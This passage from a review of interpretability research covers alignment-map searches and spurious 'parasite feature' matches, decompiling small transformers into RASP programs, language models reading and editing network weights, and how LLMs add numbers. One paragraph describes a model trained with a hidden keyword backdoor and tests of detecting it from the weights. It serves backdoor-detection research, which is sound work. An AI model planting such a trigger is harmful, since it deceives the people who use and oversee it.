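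They could not match every candidate algorithm to the network. One algorithm copies the first object and then computes the answer in a single step. The accuracy of the match stayed at about 50 per cent with every kind of map, although by the theorem a perfect map should exist. When they cut the training data from 1.28 million interventions to 1,000, the flexible map could fit more than 99 per cent of them, so they suspect that it was too small to fit the full set. The geometry of the activations may also have made a map harder to find. In the third layer, the closest activations from inputs with the same values of B1 and B2 were about 0.0003 apart, while the closest from inputs with different values were about 0.015 apart. The network had nearly erased the differences between individual objects that this algorithm needs. So we can learn something about a network from a failed search for a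 map, even when we would learn little from a successful one.

Their other experiments used Pythia, a family of open language models with saved copies from many stages of training. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. The candidate algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. The algorithm then outputs the other name.

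Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet flexible maps matched the algorithm to all four models, including the two with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which never learned the task. With random weights, the match was perfect at every size. The two smaller models matched less well after training than before. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training these models' activations bunch together in a few directions, which makes the details harder to extract.

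They followed the 410-million-parameter model through its training. The model began to manage the task at around step 3,000, but their most complex map had near-perfect accuracy from the start. With rotations, accuracy rose roughly as the model improved and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

An untrained model can't distinguish the giver of the mango from the recipient. But the map used to match the model to the algorithm is trained on a million interventions with the correct answers. The map itself can learn to detect the order of the names, then produce activations that push the remaining layers towards the right name.

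### An older argument about rocks and computers

Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 raised a similar problem in philosophy. They argued that if implementing a computation only requires some mapping from physical states to computational states, then implementation is trivial. Suppose a machine passes through the states A, B, A, and a stone warming in the sun is at 10, 11 and 12 degrees at three successive moments. If we let 10 and 12 degrees stand for A and 11 degrees for B, the stone has run the machine's computation. We could match the stone to any other three-state sequence by changing the labels.

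Geiger and colleagues call David Chalmers's answer compelling. Chalmers required that a computation's states have parts, like the separate cells of a computer's memory, and that the physical system have corresponding parts. The causal relations among the physical parts must mirror the rules by which the computation moves from state to state, including what would have happened if a part had been in a different state. The labels on the stone cover only what did happen, not what the stone would have done if the machine had started in B.

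Causal abstraction makes Chalmers's requirement precise, because interchange interventions test what happens when one part takes a different value. But Sutter and colleagues proved that if the parts can be defined by an arbitrary function of a network's activations, the network can pass every such test for an algorithm that has nothing to do with how it works.

The new result is weaker than the old claim about stones because it applies only to networks that solve the task, keep their inputs apart and have enough neurons. It doesn't imply that every physical system implements every computation. But such a network can still be matched to any algorithm with the same inputs and outputs, so such a match alone doesn't show which one the network implements. Interpretability researchers want to know which one, since they can already observe the outputs.

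The obvious remedy is to allow only simple alignment maps, such as rotations. A layer begins by multiplying activations by weights and adding them up, so the next layer can easily use any information that a linear function can extract. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable in a large pretrained language model that required a non-linear map. However, linear maps would miss how some small networks they cite store information. These networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, represent a symbol by the direction of an activation vector and its position in the sequence by the vector's magnitude.

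Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. If the maps are too simple, researchers may miss real structure, and if they are too complex, researchers may find structure that isn't there. Their intuition is that linear maps are the right choice for the Pythia models, because accuracy with rotations closely followed the models' ability, but they could not give an argument for it. Accuracy with rotations was also sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so even these linear maps may have learned part of the task.

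Researchers had the same debate about probes, because a large probe may learn to compute a variable that the network doesn't represent. They never agreed on how large a probe should be. Some compared each probe with one trained on arbitrary labels, while others reported accuracy together with a measure of the probe's complexity.

### Several explanations of the same network

Even with a restricted kind of map, a search may find more than one match. Méloux and colleagues showed that several algorithms can match the same network under interventions, and that one algorithm can match several parts of the network.

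Some of these explanations can be true together. In the equality task, one algorithm computes B1 and B2 and then compares them. Another computes B1 separately and does the rest in a single step. Any network that matches the first algorithm also matches the second, because the second is the same algorithm described without B2 as a separate step.

The two algorithms for XOR are a harder case, because neither is a summary of the other. If both match a network, a researcher who tried only one would report it with unjustified confidence. A network could also contain both, in separate groups of neurons each computing XOR. High accuracy is evidence for an algorithm only to the extent that competing algorithms score worse.

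### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that linear maps can also produce spurious matches. In their opening thought experiment, a language model chooses between "is" and "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural, and some direction in its activations controls this choice. The experiment then adds one neuron that records the gender of the subject, −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman". The model behaves exactly as before because the neuron has no outgoing connections.

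An alignment map can make the model appear to implement an absurd algorithm in which the subject's gender determines the verb, so that men take "is" and women take "are". The map does this by using a coordinate halfway between the gender neuron and the direction for number. In the table's example, the verb is plural if the value for number is above zero.

| Run | Gender neuron | Number direction | Verb |
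|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "The man next to the counter" | −1 | −0.5 | is |
| Source: "The woman next to the counter" | +1 | −0.5 | is |
| Base, with the halfway coordinate from source | 0 | +0.5 | are |

The two sentences differ only in gender, but the halfway coordinate mixes gender with number, so replacing it changes both values by 1 and makes the verb plural. Sutter and colleagues call such a match a *parasite feature*. It reads one direction that distinguishes the inputs and writes to another that controls the output, although the model never connects the two. The circuit with the idle variable D1 allows a similar match, because only the re-description links D1 to the output.

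The mathematics explains why more flexible linear maps make the problem worse. When a linear map is used to swap one coordinate, the new activations are

base + (source − base, measured along r) × w,

where r is the direction that the map reads and w the direction in which it writes. For a rotation, r and w are the same. A map that can also stretch and skew the activations can read along one direction and write mostly along another, and can amplify the change on the way. Sutter and colleagues prove that such a map exists whenever one direction separates two groups of inputs, a different direction controls the output, and the groups are compact enough that swaps within a group don't change the output. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. Because a rotation can't amplify, the groups have to be far apart compared with the change that is needed to alter the output.

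### Gender agreement and two-digit addition

Real language models have directions that separate inputs by features irrelevant to the task, even though nobody has added neurons to them as a trap. Sutter and colleagues looked for the absurd gender rule in a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. Their maps were only slightly more flexible than rotations, because each map rotated all the activations and then stretched or skewed just two coordinates. Swapping one of these coordinates strongly shifted the model's choice of verb in sentences not used in the search. Pure rotations had a weaker effect.

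The more flexible maps did not do better in every model. In Qwen2-1.5b, the best of them made the intended verb form about 17 times as likely relative to the other, compared with 8 times for the best rotation. In GPT2-medium, the figure was about 12 times for both kinds of map. Rotations may therefore also find parasites in some models.

The second task is more worrying because its algorithm is plausible, whereas nobody would seriously propose that gender determines whether a verb is plural. Llama3.1-8b, a model from Meta, answers over 99 per cent of two-digit additions correctly. Perhaps it adds the last digits, records whether to carry a one, and uses that record when it adds the tens. If so, an experimenter could run the model on 27 + 64 and replace this record with the one from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried. The model should then answer 81 instead of 91.

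A published benchmark for interpretability methods included this carry variable as a reasonable hypothesis. Searches with rotations had failed to find it, but the slightly more flexible maps succeeded. This could mean that the network did contain the variable, in a form too complicated for a rotation to find. Sutter and colleagues tested this explanation in three ways.

The researchers moved the activations to many points in the plane of the two special coordinates and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the perpendicular one. When they ran the same analysis on real subject-verb agreement, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs, as one would expect if the model used the feature.

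Next, they removed the plane from the model's activations. Accuracy on two-digit addition fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing random planes left it at 99.1 per cent on average. In the modular addition network, by contrast, removing the ten directions the algorithm needs made the answers worse than random guessing.

Finally, they searched for matches that made no arithmetical sense, in which changing the carry had to change the answer by a whole number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. The search reached an accuracy of at least 96.6 per cent for every amount. Since the method can show equally well that a carry is worth 7, it is poor evidence that the model carries tens.

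Sutter and colleagues leave open the possibility that the model has a carry variable in a non-linear form. Their definition of a parasite feature is also open to dispute, because it requires the two directions the feature links to be "causally independent" in the model, and they acknowledge that they have no formal definition of this. Grammar is enough to show that gender and number are independent, but carrying and the tens digit are related in arithmetic, so the conclusion about them depends on the three tests.

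A similar dispute arose in 2024, when Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described an illusion in which an intervention combines a direction that doesn't affect later layers with one that is normally inactive. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation may also lie partly in directions that don't affect later layers, so an intervention that uses them is not necessarily misleading.

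### Does generalization solve the problem?

Geiger and colleagues respond to the charge of triviality the same way they treat the circuit with D1. They accept strange matches as implementations in a minimal sense, and add that the operations behind such a match behave like interventions on separate variables. For example, an experimenter can set two variables in either order and get the same result. But Geiger and colleagues still expect a good explanation to predict new behaviour.

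The lookup table in the theorem fails this demand because it has no useful entries for inputs that its maker left out. Experiments also support the demand. In the main Pythia experiments, the test sentences were new but reused many names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues trained and tested their maps on different names, even the flexible maps failed on the untrained model with 410 million parameters. On the trained model, a flexible map still matched perfectly, and a rotation did reasonably well. Testing with new names therefore distinguished a model that had learned the task from one that had not, which the original test could not do.

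Testing a map on new inputs of the same kind is not enough, though. The objects in the equality task are random numbers, so practically every test input was new, yet flexible maps still reached over 80 per cent on untrained networks. Parasite features can pass a harder test. In another experiment in the 2026 paper, Sutter and colleagues trained a map so that the topic of a review, food or entertainment, controlled whether Llama3.1-8b called the review positive or negative. They then tested the map on reviews with entirely different nouns and adjectives. On average, swapping the topic made the intended label 37 times as likely relative to the other one.

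Geiger and colleagues can answer that the algorithm, not just the map, should predict new behaviour. This requirement excludes the gender rule, under which the model would write "The woman next to the counter are". It also excludes the matches with untrained Pythia models, which don't produce the right names unless someone intervenes.

We can write an algorithm that adds correctly but changes its answer by 7 if someone tampers with its carry variable. Testing ordinary sums can't rule this algorithm out, because without tampering it gets them all right. We could reject it by preferring simpler algorithms, which would favour the usual carry of ten. But the three tests called into question the match between the model and the usual carry. That carry is simple and predicts the model's answers, yet the model seems to work without the coordinates that supposedly contain it.

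The reply therefore needs a further condition, that the network uses the variable when nobody intervenes. Geiger and colleagues come close to this. They hold that part of a system represents something only if it carries the relevant information, the system uses this information for the task, and the part can misrepresent it. But they consider the first two requirements met even in the circuit with the idle D1, because changing D1 and D2 together has the expected effect. By that standard, a parasite feature would also count as used.

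Removing the candidate variable and measuring the drop in accuracy is a stricter test, but it can also mislead, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. A small drop, like the one in Llama3.1-8b, is therefore strong evidence, but not proof, that the model did not rely on the part.

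## Small networks translated into short programs

A search for an alignment map begins with an algorithm researchers already have in mind, and the map may itself carry out part of that algorithm. Researchers can also begin with the trained weights, rewrite them as a program and shorten it until a person can read it. This is called *decompilation*, the software engineering term for recovering source code from a compiled program. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, did this with small transformers and often obtained programs of only a few lines.

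### A programming language for transformers

Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced the first RASP language in 2021. Huang and colleagues use their own dialect, D-RASP. A D-RASP program starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`. For every position in the text, each variable holds a list of zeros with a single 1. In `token` the 1 marks the symbol at that position, and in `pos` it marks the position's number. The program then builds new variables with four operations.

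- `select` gives every pair of positions a score for how strongly the later one should draw on the earlier one.
- `aggregate` turns these scores into proportions and averages a variable over the positions in those proportions. Together with `select`, it does the work of an attention head.
- `element_wise_op` applies a function at each position separately, as an MLP does.
- `project` converts a variable into scores for the possible outputs.

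Three lines are enough to find the most frequent letter in a string:

```
1. shares = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
2. scores = project(inp=shares, op=(inp==out))
3. answer = softmax(scores)
```

The empty brackets in line 1 mean there is no `select`, so all positions count equally and `shares` contains each letter's share of the string. For "b a b", the shares are one third for "a" and two thirds for "b". Line 2 uses each share as its letter's score, and line 3 turns the scores into probabilities, with "b" the most probable. Nothing in the program depends on the length of the string.

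In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues published Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Compiled networks are useful for testing interpretability methods because researchers know what the methods should find, and several groups have recovered the original programs from them. Tracr shows that a transformer can run such programs, but not whether training ever produces them.

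### From weights to a program

The translation by Huang and colleagues relies on the residual stream being a sum, which before the first layer has one part for the symbol and one for the position. An attention head scores two positions by multiplying the contents of their streams, so the score is a sum of four terms: symbol with symbol, symbol with position, position with symbol, and position with position. Each term becomes a `select` line with a matrix computed from the weights. Two `aggregate` lines then collect symbols and positions, and an element-wise operation represents the MLP. The rows and columns of most matrices stand for symbols or positions rather than neurons, so a person can read from an entry how strongly one symbol attends to another.

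*Layer normalization* divides a transformer's activations by a measure of their spread. This measure depends on all parts of the sum together, so the parts no longer act separately. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that a fixed rescaling can replace the normalization with hardly any effect on the outputs. They prove that if the replacement is exact, the program computes the same outputs as the network.

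The resulting program is far too long to read. Every layer compares each variable with every other and creates new variables. In a network with four heads per layer, the number of variables can grow tenfold from layer to layer, so 2 variables enter the first layer and 2,000 enter the fourth. The fourth layer alone needs 4 × 2,000², or 16 million, `select` lines. The full program for one such network has 16,201,616 lines.

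Without writing this program out, Huang and colleagues attach an adjustable gate to each connection, starting with whole groups of lines. They train the gates to close as often as possible while keeping the outputs similar to those of the original network. A closed gate replaces the connection's contribution with a constant. They then measure the *match accuracy*, the share of inputs on which the program and the network make the same prediction at every position that counted in training. They count decompilation as successful if some program reaches 90 per cent, and they keep the shortest program that does.

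Finally, they try to replace each remaining matrix or function with a named one from a library. The matrix "k==q", for example, selects positions where two variables have the same value. If nothing in the library fits, they simplify the matrix to a few whole numbers, or inspect which inputs lead to which outputs. For the task of finding the most frequent letter, the translation of a one-layer network shrank from 56 lines to three, and that of the four-layer network shrank from 16 million lines to three.

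### What the programs look like

One network learned to recognize correctly nested brackets, with "a" for an opening bracket, "b" for a closing one and at most four brackets open at once. At each point in the string, it had to give every symbol that could come next. Huang and colleagues extracted a four-line program. With more descriptive variable names, it reads:

```
1. shares = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
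2. allowed = element_wise_op(shares)
3. scores = project(inp=allowed, op=(inp==out))
4. answer = sigmoid(scores)
```

Line 1 computes the shares of "a", "b" and a marker that starts the string. Because the marker occurs only once, its share equals that of a single symbol. After the marker and "a a b", the shares are 0.5 for "a", 0.25 for "b" and 0.25 for the marker. The first two differ by the marker's share, so one bracket is open.

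Line 2 compares these shares. It allows another "a" while the difference is less than four times the marker's share, allows "b" if there are more "a"s than "b"s, and allows the string to end only if the two are equal. Line 3 passes the results on as scores, and line 4 turns each score into a separate yes or no. In the example, "a" or "b" may come next, but the string may not end. The function in line 2 was not in the library, so Huang and colleagues worked out its rule from its outputs on sample inputs.

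The program for copying a list of different numbers could be written entirely in library operations. It records which number came just before each position, then finds the position whose preceding number is the one just written and outputs the number there. When copying 14, 23, 6, 9, the program writes 6 after 23 because 23 precedes 6 in the original list. Interpretability researchers already knew this mechanism from language models, where they call it an *induction head*. It fails if a number appears twice, followed by a different number each time. Networks trained on strings that may repeat symbols, but not pairs of neighbouring symbols, yielded two different programs, one of which records triples of symbols.

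### Short programs and longer inputs

In 2024 Hattie Zhou and colleagues proposed the *RASP length generalization conjecture*. It holds that a transformer trained on short inputs will probably handle longer ones if a short RASP program solves the task at every length. One explanation would be that the trained network runs such a program. If so, decompilation should work on networks that generalize to longer inputs and fail on the rest.

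Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on up to 150. The table gives the results for the network that generalized best on each task.

| Type of task | Tasks | Generalized to longer inputs | Decompiled, of those that generalized | Decompiled, of those that did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 11 | 8 | 8 | 0 of 3 |
| Formal languages | 17 | 14 | 9 | 0 of 3 |

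The algorithmic tasks on which the networks did not generalize were binary addition, copying strings with repeated symbols, and parity (deciding whether the number of 1s is even). The formal languages are sets of strings defined by simple rules, such as strings of nested brackets.

When networks were retrained from ten random starting points on each of the eight generalizing tasks, a few generalized but could not be decompiled, or could be decompiled but did not generalize. All ten networks trained to copy strings with unique pairs generalized, but only seven could be decompiled. On a task that interleaves three majority votes, two networks could be decompiled although none generalized by the same 90 per cent standard. The ten networks trained to find the most frequent letter had seven different sets of connections after pruning, but all decompiled to the same program. As with modular addition,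 whether networks run the same program depends on the level of description, and a RASP program doesn't specify which layer or head performs each operation.

Huang and colleagues argue that networks that don't generalize probably have no short program to find, so a failed decompilation is evidence about the network itself. Their results only partly support this. For every network in the table that the method failed to decompile, no fixed rescaling could replace layer normalization. Five of these networks generalized perfectly, including one for brackets nested up to three deep. The networks for depths two, four and twelve all yielded programs that count brackets, so the failure at depth three is more likely due to the method's assumption that such a rescaling exists than to the lack of an algorithm. But most of the networks that failed still needed a large share of their connections even when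 Huang and colleagues kept layer normalization, which suggests that their computation was more complex.

A program also has to reproduce a network's mistakes, which may be erratic on long inputs. Huang and colleagues therefore took six networks that were almost perfect up to length 50 but failed on longer inputs, and required the programs to match them only up to length 50. They could then decompile three of the networks, so a network can follow a short program on the inputs it handles well and still fail on longer ones. For the other three, the programs still matched the network on almost no inputs. These three networks are the best candidates for ones that solve a task without following a short program, at least in this language.

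The gates are used to find a program that is sufficient to reproduce the outputs, so the program may leave out other mechanisms in the network. Huang and colleagues also retrain some of the element-wise functions during simplification, and the retrained functions could compute things that the network computes elsewhere, much as a flexible alignment map can. But the method is much more constrained than fitting an arbitrary map, because the program's parts come from the network's weights and the program must agree with the network on inputs three times as long as those in training.

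All of these networks used GPT-2's older transformer design, and each learned a single task. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model may contain short programs for particular tasks, but they do not expect the model itself to reduce to one, since it has learned too many different things.

### Other networks, other assumptions

Before anyone had decompiled ordinary transformers, Eric Michaud and colleagues extracted Python code from *recurrent networks*, which read a sequence one item at a time and update an internal state. Their 2024 method, MIPS, maps the continuous states to whole numbers, tabulates how each input changes them, and searches for a formula that reproduces the table. It found correct programs for 32 of 62 tasks.

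MIPS assumes that a manageable number of whole-number states can describe the network. This suits parity, on which the transformers failed, because a recurrent network only needs to track whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. The assumption is a poor fit for tasks whose intermediate values can be any real number.

In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) changed the network itself to make it easy to translate into a program. Their *Discrete Transformer* stores each new result as a separate variable instead of adding it to a shared stream. Attention heads can only fetch a value from another position, and small MLPs, usually with two inputs each, do all the arithmetic. Each part can draw on a mixture of variables at the start of training, but is gradually restricted to specific ones.

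Once a network is trained, Zhang and colleagues test whether each attention head fetches from a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest value among recent positions. For each MLP, they use *symbolic regression*, an automated search for a formula that fits the MLP's inputs and outputs. They then assemble the pieces into Python code. On a task that asks for the XOR of the last two bits, the method recovers a step that fetches the previous bit and a formula that combines it with the current one. They report performance comparable to MIPS on the discrete tasks common to both, and they extract programs with continuous intermediate values.

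The Discrete Transformer shows that training can produce readable programs when the architecture permits little else. It is weaker evidence about ordinary transformers, which can mix variables and spread a calculation over many neurons. Only the networks of Huang and colleagues were ordinary transformers trained by standard methods.

### Language models that read and write weights

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported that OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra could read, repair and write the weights of other networks without training them. In one of eight experiments, they gave it the 17,253 weights of a game-playing network as text and asked which game the network played. It answered correctly for all four games they tried.

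In another experiment, Astra received the rules and code of Breakout, a game in which a paddle keeps a ball in play. It wrote all 20,486 weights of a network in one reply, without running any code. This network averaged 517 points, while one trained by trial and error over 500 million steps averaged 25 (Maier, 2026, *Weight-Space Programming*). In two other games, the trained networks did better.

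*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Breakout experiment three times, and Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307. Astra did equally well on mirrored and upside-down versions of the game that exist nowhere else, so it was not recalling a network from its training data. Its original network had only 815 nonzero weights. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, each translated such a network into Python without running it, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. In the network, two neurons track the ball's direction, four predict where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there.

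The written network implements a program because Astra designed a strategy and turned it into weights, as Tracr does with RASP code. By contrast, in a network that learned the same game by trial and error, almost all of the weights are non-zero and most are small. Writing weights worked poorly where no short program was available. Astra's networks for recognizing handwritten digits averaged 50 per cent accuracy, while a simple method that compares each image with the average image of each digit reached 82 per cent and a trained network reached 97 per cent.

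The reading experiments did use trained networks, but many of the answers were visible near the input. The game networks received a grid with labelled channels such as "agent" and "moving objects". *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) used a few lines of code to plot the strength of first-layer weights, and Breakout's paddle showed up as a row along the bottom. When Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games of their own, Astra recovered where things were on the board but mostly missed how the games worked. In a mole-hitting game, it found all nine holes but incorrectly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them.

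A language model interpreting a network can also answer from what it knows about common datasets rather than from the weights. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, rearranged the outputs of a network that sorted images into ten classes, then gave the network to Claude Opus 5.5. Claude correctly identified which outputs were vehicles and which were animals. It then named the individual classes as if they were in the dataset's usual order, and every pair of classes it interpreted was wrong. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, asked the same model what three small language models had been trained on. Claude answered "English" in all fifteen runs, although one had been trained on Python code and another on Japanese in Latin letters.

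In the most publicized experiment, Astra changed 0.016 per cent of the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, and raised the model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. Honnibal (2026) points out in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that, unlike in the game experiments, Astra used Python and ran the model on practice problems. The edit made the model less likely to repeat the same lines until its answer was cut off, but didn't teach it any mathematics.

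When Kundu gave Claude the same task, Claude raised the score from 6.7 to as much as 58.1 per cent with a different edit, which changed the last step before the output. About a third of the gain came simply from making the choice of words more random. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, used a standard optimization method to get the same effect as Astra's edit while changing an eighth as many weights. A successful repair can therefore reveal a cause of bad behaviour without revealing the program, if there is one, that produces the rest of the model's behaviour.

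*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested several models on 42 tasks, each scored from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.74 for reading networks and 0.83 for writing them, but 0.40 for repairs, most of which involved language models. It did no better than chance at telling impossible edits from difficult ones.

Astra came closest to recovering an algorithm from trained weights when Takehi and colleagues gave it Python and the middle layers of three small language models. It multiplied weight matrices from different layers to identify exactly the attention heads that copy earlier text, the same kind of mechanism that Huang and colleagues extracted as a program. In Kundu's replication, Claude's answer included the right head in all fifteen runs. The mechanism was already known in both cases, and researchers had published the technique in 2021.

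They had less success with behaviour that has no such textbook description. Goworek and colleagues trained a language model to write gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared, then asked Astra to distinguish it from a clean model by reading the weights without running code. Astra chose correctly in all ten runs because some rarely used symbols had left traces in the weights, but it never found the keyword or worked out that the model would write gibberish.

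## How large language models add numbers

The small networks that learned modular addition were trained only on that task. A large language model learns to add as a by-product of learning to predict text, and it uses the same weights to complete "36 + 59 =" as it does to complete recipes and news reports. In 2024 and 2025, researchers who looked inside such models reached seemingly contradictory conclusions. One group found a large collection of heuristics and no algorithm, while another found a version of the clock algorithm, which adds numbers by adding angles.

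Both groups used numbers that the model reads as single *tokens*, the units in which a language model reads and writes text. The Llama 3 models have a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so the input doesn't show that 36 consists of a 3 and a 6. The school method works on separate digits, so it is not an obvious method for these models to learn.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues found the subtraction neurons described earlier in a study of Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, an older open model with six billion parameters. To locate the parts involved in arithmetic, they swapped the outputs of individual parts between problems such as 226 − 68 and 21 + 17. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position of the text, where MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. When they replaced the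 output of every part outside this circuit with its average, the circuit preserved 96 per cent of the model's performance, measured by the score of the right answer.

About 200 neurons in each later layer, or 1.5 per cent of the layer's neurons, were enough for this. Nikankin and colleagues drew up a list of rules by looking at what activated these neurons. Some neurons respond when an operand or the answer lies in a certain range, others when it leaves a certain remainder when divided by a given number or matches a pattern of digits. For example, the rule "the first number is even" covers 226 − 68. The researchers counted a neuron as following a rule if the rule covered at least 60 per cent of the problems that activated the neuron most. By this measure, 91 per cent of the neurons followed at least one rule.

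When they then switched off the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems that rule covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and it fell less on other problems. Switching off neurons for several of the rules that cover a problem did far more damage than switching off the same number of neurons for unrelated rules. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined, so they saw no sign that these rules had replaced an earlier mechanism. They concluded that the models combine many memorized rules, rather than memorizing answers or running an algorithm.

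### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8b on all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models answered 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent of them correctly. Instead of starting with neurons, the researchers asked how the models represent a number *a*, and found that nine values capture most of what addition requires:

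*a*, together with cos(2π*a*/T) and sin(2π*a*/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The first value places the number on a line, and each pair places it on a circle, where its position repeats with period T. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark also use that name for the version with four circles.

The helix was tested by giving GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number and replacing the activations at that number with the helix's reconstruction of the activations for the right one. This raised the right answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the right number's actual activations. Reconstructions using nine directions chosen by a standard statistical method raised it by 6.13, and those using a nine-term polynomial by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. When the helix was fitted to only 80 per cent of the numbers, it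 also worked on the rest.

In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of both numbers to the last token position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. For 36 + 59, 36 is at 216 degrees on the circle with period 10, and 59 is at 324 degrees. The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is the same angle as 180 degrees, where every number that ends in 5 is located. On the circle with period 100, the angles are about 130 and 212 degrees, which add up to 342 degrees, the angle for 95.

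A model could add two numbers by adding their distances along a line, but this needs great precision. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a line fitted GPT-J's representations of the numbers from 0 to 99 almost perfectly. Yet adding positions on that line gave the right answer to less than 20 per cent of sums below 100, while GPT-J got more than 80 per cent right.

Kantamneni and Tegmark did not find out how the MLPs combine the helices for two numbers into the helix for their sum. They suspect that the MLPs use the same trigonometric identities as the clock algorithm, but a pizza-like method would also produce that helix. The sum's helix had less effect on the answer in Llama3.1-8b than in the other two models, and they think it probably uses additional methods.

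### Rough size and last digit

A third account comes from work on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers trained a substitute network to imitate the model's MLPs with *features*, units that are easier to interpret than neurons, and traced how these features affect one another. For 36 + 59, some features respond to the approximate size of the numbers and promote answers in a certain range. Others respond to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and promote answers that end in 5. If the first group narrows the answer to between 88 and 97, 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

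A substitute network may work differently from the original, so the researchers also altered the features inside Claude itself. The results supported the view that Claude uses two separate paths to add. Almost no feature represented the complete answer until the last layers.

Each of these features is a narrow rule, as in a bag of heuristics. But the path for the last digit has the same function as the circle with period 10, and the path for rough size has the same function as the line and the circle with period 100. The match is incomplete because some important features respond to numbers that begin with certain digits, such as 95, and no short sum of waves describes these features.

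### Six months after August

By 2026, Joshua Engels and colleagues had found that language models also arrange the months and the days of the week in circles in their activations. A model could work out which month is six months after August by starting at August and going halfway round the circle to February. This would be the clock algorithm with a period of 12, and small networks trained on modular addition do use circles in this way.

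Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that, to find the month six months after August, Llama3.1-8b instead treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14 with the mechanism it uses for ordinary sums, and then converts 14 to February.

They used distributed alignment search, restricted to rotations, to find directions that carry the starting month, the number of months to add and the answer. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap either input at the last position of the text. For example, when they inserted October from "six months after October" into "two months after April", the model answered December. These swaps worked 93 to 99 per cent of the time for months, weekdays and hours. Just after this MLP, success for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, but swapping the answer now worked 85 per cent of the time for months and over 94 per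 cent for the other tasks. The two inputs therefore seem to merge in this MLP. In ordinary sums the answer appeared at the same point, but the inputs were harder to separate beforehand, with success rates of 62 and 64 per cent.

These searches could have found spurious matches, like those in the earlier section on alignment maps. Swaps between different tasks are a harder test. When Feucht and colleagues inserted activations from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. At layer 18, such swaps gave the predicted answer at least 40 per cent of the time in each of the three cyclic tasks, and for months they were about as accurate as the model without intervention.

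In the other direction, activations from "six months after August" made the model complete an unrelated sum with 14. For months, this worked in more than 60 per cent of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. The model never answered with a month. It also gave different numbers for questions with the same answer, such as 9 and 21 for two questions whose answer is September. On a circle of twelve months, 9 and 21 would be the same point.

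Feucht and colleagues then looked for the neurons that do the addition. They selected the 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of the total, whose outputs overlapped most strongly with the directions that carry the answer to ordinary sums. These included all but one of the neurons that passed the same test for months, weekdays or hours. The table shows the model's accuracy when they set these neurons, or all the others in that layer, to zero. The cyclic tasks cover one full cycle.

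| Task | Normal accuracy | Without the 28 neurons | With only the 28 neurons in layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% |

The neurons fall into groups that respond to the sum with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to a circle with the same period. No group has a period of 7, 12 or 24. For "four hours after 18:00", each group's outputs add up to an arrow pointing to the position of 22 on its circle.

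The evidence that these circles control the answer is weaker. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on ordinary sums to read the position on each circle, then used the probes' directions to change the sum to a chosen number. Changing the sum for "four months after March" from 7 to 6, for instance, should change the answer from July to June. This worked on average in every task, but only when they made the circles ten times their normal size. Even then, it largely failed for some questions, such as "three months after January". They suggest that the circles in layer 18 may not fully override what later layers compute. Such a large change shows that later layers respond to these directions, but not that the directions determine the answer at their normal strength. The swaps between tasks are better evidence because they use activations that the model produces itself.

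Feucht and colleagues also say they do not understand how the model numbers the weekdays. The swaps gave sensible results only if Monday counted as 5, but the steering worked best if Saturday counted as 0, which would make Monday 2.

### Why the circle of months misled

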